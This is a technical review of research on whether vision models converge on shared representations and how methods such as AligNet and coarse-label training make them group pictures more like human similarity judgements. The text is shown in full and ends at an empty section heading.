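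Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute parts of both accounts in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared, so the supposedly global test mostly repeated the local one.

Shi and colleagues also question the correction of CKA. Its threshold may be too strict, because the highest score on shuffled data can come from a layer especially prone to chance similarity, while the highest real score comes from a different layer. In one language-model family, the correction turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, larger language models still agreed better after the correction. Whether global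 structure converges is therefore unsettled, and Gröger and colleagues' result is better read as a lack of evidence for convergence than as evidence against it.

Models can also have similar representations because they share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models had an average CKA similarity of 0.864 with one another before training and 0.612 after.

### What the shared part contains

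A single similarity score doesn't show what two models have in common. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) took 162 vision models and broke down the similarities each one found among 22,248 THINGS pictures into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every picture a value of zero or more. One dimension might be high for animals and another for red things. They measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect recurrence. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54.

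People looked at the pictures with the highest values on each of a sample of these dimensions and said what the pictures had in common. They could make no sense of 78% of the least shared dimensions, but only 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% reflected a kind of object or another concept, sometimes combined with a common appearance. Models therefore share some of the categories that people use, although few of the networks had learned from human similarity judgements.

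This supports the idea of convergence but not a role for scale. A model's average score was not reliably correlated with its number of parameters (0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). Training on the larger ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet made no difference either. Among networks of the same design trained on different visual tasks, those that learned to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions.

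Models with more widely shared dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better (a correlation of 0.76). When Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half, the more shared half matched 42% of human choices and the other half 37%, with chance at 33%. Both scores are low, partly because each half has only 25 dimensions, but the difference was reliable.

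The shared dimensions are only part of what a model represents, and the less shared ones contributed just as much to its overall similarities. This helps explain an earlier result from some of the same researchers. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found that people judged similarity mainly by concepts, whereas an image classifier relied mainly on visual properties.

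Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons in separately trained models that respond to the same inputs. In vision models of up to 5 billion parameters, the number of these shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. A network with ten times as many neurons had three to five times as many shared ones, so they made up a smaller fraction of the network. The shared neurons in larger models were also more selective, responding more clearly to a single concept.

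### From other models to people

Models could converge completely and still not see as people do. If two classifiers with the same classes both reached full neural collapse, the angle between any two class averages would be the same, so their tables of similarities between classes would be identical. Both would place the wolf as far from the dog as from the teapot. In a less extreme case, CORnet-S made mistakes that were far more like those of ResNet-50 than like people's.

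Even if capable models converge on one representation, people may not share it. In their review of brain and language research, López-Cardona and colleagues say that if larger models approach an ideal representation of reality, they should also become more like the brain, but only if the brain has that representation too.

Huh and colleagues offer some support for this premise. They argue that brains and networks both have to extract structure from the same world, and that evolution shaped human vision for tasks that researchers also set for networks, such as finding and recognising objects. Koepke and colleagues are more doubtful, and draw on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species lives in its own perceptual world. A bat's world consists largely of echoes and a tick's of differences in temperature. People also judge things by how they use them, for example when they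 group a ball with a racket, and a collection of photographs may contain only part of this knowledge.

Models may also agree with people because of the choices people make in building and testing them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often set out to build systems that perform or reason like people, which could make models human-like even if other forms of intelligence are possible. Mahner and colleagues note a similar limitation in their own study, whose models were mostly suited to tasks that people find useful and whose pictures showed everyday objects. Such choices act as a prior, and if they cause the convergence, it is weak evidence that scale alone leads to human-like vision. The experiment with DINOv3 is consistent with this explanation, since training on everyday photographs made the model more brain-like than training on the same number of satellite pictures.

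Mahner and colleagues also tested whether making a model more human-like makes it more like other models. In eight of nine models given further training on human similarity judgements, the dimensions became more widely shared with other models. The argument from scale depends on the reverse claim, that making models more alike makes them more human-like, which remains untested.

### What a representation is about

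Philosophers have long doubted that correlation is enough to determine what a mental state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply this doubt to Huh and colleagues' claim, using a problem that Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and occasionally when a horse stands in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes an error. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and on that reading there is no error. It also correlates with the pattern of light on the retina, and correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the state represents.

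Comparing two models doesn't solve this problem. If every dog and wolf in a collection stands in snow, two networks may both place dogs near wolves because both respond to snow. Their similarity tables will match each other, and perhaps human judgements too. Landau and Keren accept the modest claim that large models develop similar and useful structures, but argue that this evidence doesn't show that the models represent reality itself.

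They see the chance similarities that Gröger and colleagues corrected for as a practical example of Fodor's problem, but the parallel is loose. Shuffling the captions removes agreement that would arise between unrelated models. It would not remove the agreement about snow, because the snow is in the pictures.

One influential answer to Fodor is that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. In classical versions of this view, the function comes from evolution, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that it can also come from learning, so an artificial network could have representations in this sense. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how the rest of a network uses a representation and how this use contributes to the network's successes and failures. In the dogs and wolves example, one could replace the snow with grass, or alter the part of the representation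 that responds to snow, and see whether the network still treats the two animals alike.

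## AligNet: training vision models on human similarity judgements

If networks don't reliably learn to group things as people do, researchers can train them to do so. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes one method, AligNet. It starts from the observation that vision models capture local structure well, for instance that two breeds of dog are alike, but are much less systematic about global structure, such as what a dog and a fish have in common. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background.

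### Moving the groups without scrambling the neighbours

Researchers were adjusting networks' representations to fit human judgements before AligNet. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) describes a method that learns a weight for each number in a representation. Attarian (2020) found in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* that a full matrix, which can also mix the numbers, fits the judgements significantly better.

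But the matrix that best fits human judgements can make a network worse at other tasks. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) showed this with CLIP's large transformer in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. A linear probe of the kind used in the odd-one-out study raised its agreement with people on THINGS from 46.7% to 60.1%, but its average accuracy at learning new classes from five examples each fell from 67.7% to 47.6%. To see why, they compared the nearest neighbour of each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures before and after applying the matrix, and found that only 12.2% kept the same one. THINGS triplets mostly show three unrelated objects, so they don't prevent a matrix from scrambling the differences between similar ones, such as two beagles.

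Their remedy, gLocal, learns a matrix $W$ that minimises three terms (and a constant shift, which I leave out here for simplicity):

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\lVert W - mI\rVert^2 .$$

$L_{\text{global}}$ is the probe's loss on the human choices. $L_{\text{local}}$ grows when a picture's similarities to other ImageNet pictures differ from what they were before $W$ was applied. The last term keeps $W$ close to $mI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $m$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$. Multiplying by $mI$ scales every representation by the same factor and leaves all angles unchanged. With gLocal, 76.3% of the pictures kept their nearest neighbour, and agreement on THINGS was still 60.05%. Accuracy from five examples rose to 69.9%, above the original network's. The last term accounted for most of the preservation of nearest neighbours,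 since 73.7% of the pictures kept theirs even without $L_{\text{local}}$.

The method did not consistently improve performance on such tasks for networks trained only on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that a linear map can only rearrange concepts that a representation already contains, and that ImageNet networks may lack some of the concepts people use to organise things.

### From people to a teacher, and from the teacher to students

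AligNet goes further and retrains the whole network. THINGS alone was not enough for this, because its millions of judgements cover only 1,854 pictures. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that large models trained directly on so few pictures overfit and forget much of what they could do before. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained two models this way. In almost every setting, the models became worse at learning ImageNet classes from one example, and they didn't match AligNet even on THINGS.

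They therefore used the human judgements to adapt a single network, the teacher, which they then used to generate judgements about many more pictures. The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained to match pictures with text. They kept its parameters fixed and fitted only an affine map, $\mathbf{x}' = W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$, which multiplies each representation by a matrix and adds a constant vector.

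Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted the map to estimated probabilities instead of single answers, and kept the penalty that holds $W$ close to $mI$. When one person picks the candelabra from a knife, a table and a candelabra, that answer doesn't show whether other people would choose differently. VICE, the statistical model of the THINGS answers, can estimate how a group would split, for example 40%, 32% and 28%. After the map was fitted to these estimates, the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, compared with a ceiling of about 67%.

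Next, they ran ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures through the adapted teacher and sorted the results into clusters with k-means, which assigns each picture to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its pictures, and repeats. They built ten million triplets by drawing two pictures from one cluster and a third from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. Students trained on randomly drawn triplets were considerably worse at learning new classes from one example. Using ImageNet's labels to find the related pair worked as well as using the clusters, so the method needs related pairs but doesn't need labels to find them.

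In the last step, a student network learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. As in the linear probe, a softmax turns a triplet's three pairwise similarities into probabilities. If $p_k$ is the teacher's probability for pair $k$ and $q_k$ the student's, the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k} .$$

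Suppose the teacher's similarities for a dog, a wolf and a teapot are 4, 2 and 1, while the student's are 2, 1 and 3:

| Pair | Teacher's similarity | $p$ | Student's similarity | $q$ | $p\log(p/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 4 | 0.844 | 2 | 0.245 | 1.045 |
| dog–teapot | 2 | 0.114 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.027 |
| wolf–teapot | 1 | 0.042 | 3 | 0.665 | −0.116 |

The teacher's odd one out is the teapot, while the student's is the dog. The last column adds up to a loss of about 0.96. The slope of the loss with respect to each of the student's similarities is $q-p$, which is −0.60 for the dog and wolf, 0.62 for the wolf and teapot, and −0.02 for the dog and teapot. Training therefore pulls the first pair together, pushes the second apart, and barely changes the third. The loss reaches zero when the student's three probabilities equal the teacher's. Unlike cross-entropy on labels, this loss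 depends on all three relations.

The example uses a temperature of 1 for both networks, so the similarities enter the softmax unchanged. In training, Muttenthaler and colleagues first divided the student's similarities by 100. To match the teacher in the example, the student would then need similarities of 400, 200 and 100, or any others with the same differences.

The full objective also includes $\lambda\lVert\theta^*-\theta\rVert^2$, where $\theta^*$ are the student's parameters before this training and $\theta$ its current ones. This penalty grows as the parameters move away from their old values, which helps the student keep what it had already learned. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), this last stage takes several orders of magnitude less computation than retraining the models from scratch.

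### Levels: broad kinds, close relatives and class boundaries

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of odd-one-out judgements called Levels, with usable answers from 473 people recruited online. Levels contains three kinds of triplet. Broad triplets show three different categories, fine-grained triplets show three pictures from the same category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. All the pictures come from ImageNet, where dogs and birds are heavily over-represented, so the researchers sampled evenly from 717 wider categories. Five people judged each triplet, and a model scores a point when it agrees with the majority.

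The table gives each model's score in per cent before and after AligNet training. ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers of increasing size trained on ImageNet labels, and CapPa was trained to write captions. The other students are DINOv2, its predecessor DINOv1 and a smaller model related to the teacher.

| Model | Broad | Fine-grained | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1 → 67.1 | 51.3 → 58.9 | 92.2 → 93.8 |
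| ViT-B | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| ViT-L | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| CapPa | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| Agreement among people | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

On broad triplets, where guessing gives 33%, the larger ImageNet models started out barely better than chance. All seven ended up above the human figure of 61.9%. The model and human figures measure different things, so this doesn't mean that the models understand human similarity better than people do. The researchers got the human figure by comparing each person's answer with the most common answer among the other four. Suppose three of five people pick the teapot, one the dog and one the wolf. Whoever is left out, the most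 common answer among the rest is still the teapot, so three of the five match it and human agreement is 60%. A model that picks the teapot scores 100% on the same triplet.

The 61.9% therefore describes how well a typical individual predicts the group, and a model that has learned the most common answer can beat it. The best possible score is probably below 100%, because where opinion is divided, another five people might have produced a different majority, and no model could predict from the pictures which majority a particular five would produce.

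The fine-grained results are weaker. Six of the seven models improved, all but DINOv1, and every model stayed below the human figure of 65.9%. Even these gains are perhaps surprising, because the THINGS judgements contain little information about differences within a category. Most models were already good at class boundaries, as expected of networks trained to separate classes. ViT-L gained only 0.6 points there, while CapPa, which had never been trained to separate classes directly, gained 23.

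Among the three ImageNet transformers, the largest agreed least with people on broad triplets before AligNet training and most afterwards. The larger transformers also gained more on other tasks, with accuracy from ten examples per class rising by 2.4 points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L. So here more parameters helped a network become human-like, but only once the objective rewarded it. The evidence is limited, since it comes from three models of one family and the differences after training are small.

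Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two of Google's multimodal models on the triplets, asking them to name the odd picture out in words. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.0% on broad triplets, 58.8% on fine-grained ones and 89.2% on class boundaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3%, 61.3% and 89.9%. The researchers conclude that both do substantially worse than the AligNet models. This is true of the broad triplets, but on fine-grained ones Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than five of the seven AligNet students. It also beat all seven original vision models on broad triplets, though the researchers report no training on THINGS for it. Both Gemini models date from 2025 and have had several successors, so the size of AligNet's lead over current systems is unknown.

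The evidence that everyday categories don't help is also mixed. The researchers say that models trained on ecoset, a collection built from such categories, are "worse aligned" in most settings. But in their table, which covers four network designs and three kinds of triplet, ecoset scores higher in six of twelve comparisons. On broad triplets, it scores higher in three of the four designs. Inception v3 scored 45.9% after training on ecoset and 36.1% after training on ImageNet.

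Levels also records how long people took to respond. The median was 2.0 seconds for class boundaries, 3.1 for fine-grained triplets and 3.3 for broad ones. People tended to be slower on triplets they disagreed about, so response time is a rough sign of uncertainty. A model's uncertainty is the entropy of its three probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal. On broad triplets, the rank correlation between response time and model entropy was between −0.01 and 0.18 for the original models and between roughly 0.4 and 0.5 after AligNet training. The students were not trained on response times, but they learned from a teacher fitted to estimates of human disagreement, which probably explains the improvement.

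### One example per class, and unfamiliar breeds

A network that groups lizards with other animals should need fewer examples to learn what an animal is. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this with *one-shot* classification, in which a simple classifier on top of the frozen network is trained on one labelled picture of each class. They tested four models on ten image collections, including birds, flowers and scenes, before and after AligNet training. Accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 comparisons. DINOv2's accuracy on cat and dog breeds rose by a factor of 2.7.

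AligNet training improved every model on all four BREEDS tests, and the weakest models gained most. In these tests, the training and test pictures of a class come from different subgroups, so a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that people can recognise but models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

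AligNet training made the SigLIP models slightly worse on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures, and on drawings and sculptures. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, still benefited in most of the one-shot and BREEDS tests, but the effect on altered versions of ImageNet was negligible or harmful. The gains may therefore shrink as ordinary pretraining improves.

### A teacher without the human judgements

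These results don't yet show that human judgements caused the improvement. The students also learned from a large, capable network, and this might have helped them whatever people thought of dogs and teapots. To separate the two influences, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had never been fitted to THINGS. They call the result UnAligNet. As a further comparison, they left the students' parameters alone and fitted a linear map directly to the human judgements, as they had done with the teacher. These are the scores on broad triplets, in per cent:

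| Model | Original | Linear map only | Unaligned teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (ImageNet) | 36.1 | 41.0 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| ViT-L (ImageNet) | 35.5 | 41.8 | 57.8 | 68.6 |
| DINOv1 (ImageNet) | 52.4 | 57.8 | 55.9 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| CapPa | 43.0 | 66.7 | 53.6 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9 | 68.2 | 51.7 | 68.5 |

ViT-B gained 32 points, about 20 of them with the unaligned teacher and the other 12 from the human judgements. The unaligned teacher lowered DINOv2's score, so its whole gain depended on the human judgements. Every model in the table scored at least nine points higher with the aligned teacher than with the unaligned one. On fine-grained triplets, the aligned teacher's advantage was much smaller, between 0.1 and 7 points across the seven students.

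In one-shot classification, most of the benefit came from the training procedure and from learning from a stronger teacher network. Making the teacher more human-like first helped a little more. AligNet did better than UnAligNet in 80 of 110 comparisons, a difference that is statistically reliable but small. The headline results for generalisation therefore overstate what human judgements contribute.

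In a separate experiment, the researchers took pairs of pictures from each ImageNet category that one version of ViT-B represents as much more alike than the other does, and asked 49 people to rate the similarity of the 200 most extreme pairs. The ratings correlated with AligNet's similarities at 0.64 and with UnAligNet's at −0.12, and all 49 people gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet represents as closer. However, participants were told to judge the pictures' content and ignore their superficial appearance, and UnAligNet seemed to separate pictures by superficial features, such as whether they were in colour or black and white. The experiment confirms that AligNet's similarities reflect content, but the ratings might have matched AligNet less well if people had been free to use any kind of similarity.

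### Is the test too much like the training?

The students learned to pick the odd one out among ImageNet pictures, which is also the task in Levels, so some of the improvement may be skill at this format. But the models also came closer to people on tasks with a different format. For example, ViT-B's correlation with the way people arranged 118 pictures on a screen rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

The results are more mixed for numerical ratings. When people rated how similar pictures from the same category were, AligNet training brought models closer to their ratings for animals and cars, but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture and vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that animals and cars appear more often in THINGS. If so, AligNet teaches models human similarity judgements for the categories people were asked about, and the improvement doesn't automatically extend to others.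 Training also hardly changed agreement with judgements about small distorted patches of a picture, which involve a very different kind of similarity.

After the training, the seven students also represented pictures in much the same way as one another, because they all had the same teacher. This similarity is therefore not evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, as it might be if the networks had been trained independently.

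### How much of the teacher comes from scale?

Scale may still deserve some of the credit, because the teacher was itself trained on an enormous number of pictures with text. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose it partly because earlier work had found such models closest to people. The linear map column in the table above also supports a role for scale. The map uses the same human judgements for every model, but it raised the ImageNet models by only five or six points, to between 41% and 58%, while the three models trained on larger collections all reached 66% to 68%. For CapPa and SigLIP, the map alone did about as well on broad triplets as the whole AligNet procedure. It seems that a model must first learn the relevant concepts from a large and varied collection, and that human judgements then adjust how much weight it gives them.

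Even with all this training, the teacher scored only 50.2% on broad triplets before the researchers fitted the map. Scale had supplied the information, but not the weight that people give to each part of it. The researchers added that weighting with a single linear map fitted to judgements about 1,854 pictures, a small correction compared with the training.

To test whether a network needs the earlier training, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a ViT-B from random parameters on the teacher's answers alone. It came close to the other students on THINGS and on the two broadest BREEDS tests, but its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for the SigLIP student of the same size. A network can learn from the teacher's judgements how broad kinds relate, but they are a poor way to learn what individual things look like.

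### Alike in what respect, and to whom?

AligNet gives each picture one fixed representation, so each pair of pictures has one fixed similarity. But Attarian found, in line with older work in psychology, that people's similarity judgements can be asymmetric, so that X may resemble Y more than Y resembles X. Neither a cosine nor a dot product can express this, because both give the same number in either direction.

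Similarity also depends on what else is in view. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a cart drawn by a horse. A model that ignores context rejects the dog, because the other two are vehicles. When the three appear alongside a picture of a deer, people reject the canoe. To capture this, Born and colleagues compute the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ in the context of picture $c$ as

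$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{\top} A_c\, \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_j ,$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_j$ are representations of length 1 and a small network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context picture. Suppose the two numbers in a representation stand for "animal" and "vehicle", with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer leads to a matrix that doubles the first product and halves the second, the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out.

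They tested the method on more than 125,000 trials kept out of training. The data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each model predicted. The middle column shows the results of using the same map in every context.

| Representation | Unchanged | Fixed map | Map that depends on context |
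|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT with AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |

Taking context into account added seven to ten points to every model, including those already trained with AligNet. With context included, AligNet training added only 0.3 points to SigLIP but 13 to the ImageNet transformer. This fits the earlier pattern, in which models with richer pretraining needed less than the full procedure.

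The gain from context may be partly an effect of how Born and colleagues built the test. They made each triplet from the two pictures a person had chosen as most like the context picture and one the person had passed over, which they counted as the odd one out. A model can therefore do well by picking the two pictures closest to the context picture, without changing how it compares them with each other. The matrix $A_c$ is flexible enough to learn this shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that people never said the two chosen pictures were like each other, and that converting the choices into triplets may have introduced regularities of its own.

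A more direct approach is to name the aspect that matters. For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, people gave about a million judgements on about 24,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures, each time choosing the picture that differed most in a named aspect, such as colour, pose or background. DreamSim, an existing similarity measure that takes no account of the aspect named, agreed with 50.5% of these judgements, while two people agreed with each other 67.5% of the time. Averaged over all aspects, the best model without special training fell 9.1 points short of the human figure, and training on the new judgements cut the shortfall to 2.8. On pictures made by 17 image-processing methods that the model wasn't trained on, the shortfall fell only from 15.8 to 10.0.

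As with Levels, a model that gives the most common answer can score higher than the rate at which two people agree, so the remaining distance is larger than 2.8 points. The trained model also still mixes up different aspects of similarity. When asked to compare pictures by the number of objects, it rated a picture of two ducks as closer to another picture of two ducks than to a picture of two other objects, even though all three showed the same number.

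It is less clear how to handle differences between people. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that similarity judgements may vary between individuals and cultures, and that perfect agreement with people, flaws included, may not be desirable. Their participants in Levels were fluent English speakers between 18 and 50 who had signed up for paid online studies. The paper on the metric for separate aspects likewise acknowledges that its annotators don't represent all viewers. AligNet's use of probabilities doesn't solve this problem. The target is 50% for each of two answers both when everyone hesitates between them and when half the population is sure of one and half is sure of the other. In the second case, the student learns to be uncertain even though every person was sure.

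## Eight broad classes instead of a thousand

AligNet's teacher learned from millions of human judgements how broad kinds of things relate. A network might not need those judgements if its training stopped rewarding it for separating things that people group together. Training on ImageNet's 1,000 labels teaches a network to separate even breeds of dog. Yash Mehta and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University replaced those labels with between two and 64 broad ones. In their 2026 preprint, *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, they report that a network trained on just eight classes matched people's similarity judgements better than CLIP or DINOv3 did, without being trained on any such judgements.

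### Splitting ImageNet at the median

The labels come from a pretrained network, the source, which turns each of ImageNet's 1.26 million pictures into a vector. Mehta and Bonner scaled these vectors to length 1 and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, called the first principal component, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Every picture has a score on each component. Pictures above the median score get a 1 and the rest get a 0, so $n$ components give $2^n$ classes. With three components, the class number is $4b_1 + 2b_2 + b_3$, where each $b$ is 0 or 1. Here is an example with invented scores and all three medians at zero:

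| Picture | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | $b_1b_2b_3$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.31 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 110 | 6 |
| Wolf | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.11 | 110 | 6 |
| Teapot | −0.35 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 010 | 2 |
| Cup | −0.30 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 000 | 0 |

The dog and the wolf now share a label, so cross-entropy no longer pushes them apart. But the method doesn't always group things as a person would. The teapot and the cup get different labels because they lie on opposite sides of the second median.

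When CLIP is the source, the first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second separates large cats from fruit on branches. The eight classes are broad and contain between 94,000 and 221,000 pictures each.

The source only supplies the labels. Mehta and Bonner trained new networks from random parameters on about a million of the pictures, using 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes or the original 1,000. Most of the networks resembled AlexNet. Within each comparison, the pictures, network design and training recipe stayed the same and only the labels changed.

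### Closer to people than CLIP

Mehta and Bonner used RSA to compare the networks with brains and people, without fitting anything to the human or monkey data. They chose each network's best layer using separate pictures. The brain data were fMRI recordings from eight people and electrode recordings from two macaques. In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network. In the early visual areas, training made little difference, and in the macaques' V1 an untrained network did best.

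With a linear formula fitted to the fMRI data, the eight-class networks came close to the 1,000-class network, but matching it took 32 classes. For visual cortex, broad labels seem to be about as good as fine ones but not clearly better.

The advantage was much larger for human similarity judgements. These came from a statistical model of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers about the THINGS objects. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes agreed with them better than the 1,000-class network and all ten pretrained models in the comparison did. For 82% of the objects, the eight-class network was closer than the 1,000-class network to human judgements of how similar the object was to all the others. Agreement improved most for living things and least for clothing and body parts.

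Networks trained on broad labels also needed far fewer pictures. Mehta and Bonner trained networks with CLIP-derived labels on 10,000 pictures, ten from each ImageNet class. These networks matched the THINGS judgements better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a hundred times as many pictures. Even with 64 classes, the labels for 10,000 pictures contain at most 60,000 bits (yes-or-no answers), compared with about ten million in the full set of ImageNet labels. However, CLIP was itself trained on 400 million captioned pictures, so the whole procedure used far more data than those 10,000 pictures.

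The general pattern held for ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, so it isn't limited to a small, old design. The evidence for these three is weaker, because the researchers trained each version only once and tested the transformer after 20 of its 90 planned passes through the training pictures.

The eight-class network's lead over CLIP might disappear after linear probing. Mehta and Bonner fitted linear formulas to the brain recordings, but for the similarity judgements they compared raw distances between representations. In the odd-one-out study, CLIP did well only after a linear probe had reweighted its representation. Mehta and Bonner also didn't test the lead over the pretrained models for statistical significance or include AligNet's models in the comparison.

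Label smoothing may also explain part of the gap between eight classes and 1,000. All the new networks used it, and it lowered agreement with people in the odd-one-out study, perhaps because it treats all wrong answers alike. That matters less when dogs and wolves share a label. Smoothing doesn't explain the lead over CLIP and DINOv3, which have quite different objectives.

### How human knowledge gets into the labels

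How the eight classes are made matters. When Mehta and Bonner applied the same procedure to raw pixels, the classes reflected properties such as brightness and contrast, and networks trained on them matched the higher visual areas less well than untrained networks did. One might suspect that the useful content of the broad classes comes from the captions CLIP was trained on.

Captions aren't essential, though. Networks trained on eight or more classes derived from DINOv3, which learned from pictures alone, also beat the 1,000-class network on the THINGS judgements. People still chose what to photograph and which pictures to put into ImageNet. The principal components depend on those choices, but they are a much weaker form of human input than captions or similarity judgements.

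In another experiment, Mehta and Bonner used human knowledge explicitly, building eight classes from three distinctions known to matter in the visual cortex: natural or artificial, small (fits in a hand) or large, and indoor or outdoor. A language model sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes by name, and the researchers corrected the results. The network trained on these eight classes matched the 1,000-class network in agreement with visual cortex and agreed better with human similarity judgements, though it did slightly worse than the network trained on CLIP's classes.

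This experiment reveals more about what an objective must contain. The ordinary network is trained to identify the breed of dog in each picture, but nothing in its objective groups the breeds together. The handcrafted labels add that grouping, and they require little human knowledge, since sorting 1,000 classes by three distinctions takes only 3,000 yes-or-no decisions. Apart from those decisions, the new labels contain less information than the old ones, at most three bits per picture instead of about ten.

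Three bits is a less meaningful limit for CLIP's classes. As Mehta and Bonner point out, it limits the label on each picture but not the knowledge used to draw the boundaries between classes. The labels may work because they keep only the directions in which CLIP's representations vary most, which would be a crude form of reweighting. The researchers found that reducing a 1,000-class network to its main components did not have the same effect. Reducing CLIP to its main components would test this explanation more directly.

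Labels from the upper levels of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, gave weaker results. They led to better agreement with human judgements than ImageNet's labels only when there were at least ten classes, and to better agreement with visual cortex only when there were 57. So making the classes broad and meaningful to people isn't enough to improve on ImageNet's labels.

### Does the test favour broad groups?

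RSA compares every pair of objects, and most pairs consist of two quite different things. A network can therefore score well by getting broad groups right, even if it captures none of the differences within them. In the first section's RSA example, a model that only separates natural things (the dog and the wolf) from artificial ones (the teapot and the cup) would give dog–wolf and teapot–cup a similarity of 1 and the other four pairs 0. Its rank correlation with people would be 0.83, higher than the 0.77 of the more detailed model in that section, even though it can't tell a dog from a wolf.

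People do rely heavily on broad groups, so this doesn't make the result an artefact. Researchers noticed years ago that networks give these groups too little weight. According to *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, categories were much less dominant in convolutional networks than in human judgements. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* found that models with little or no training on labels failed to reproduce the categories visible in recordings from the inferotemporal cortex. Eight-class training corrects a real fault, and AligNet's largest gains were also on broad distinctions.

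The figure of 82% doesn't show whether it improves anything else, because each object's score still depends on its similarity to objects of every kind. An animal can score better just because the network now places it farther from furniture. A test limited to one kind of object, like the fine-grained triplets in Levels, would show whether the network also matches people's judgements of similarity among animals.

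### What broad labels leave out

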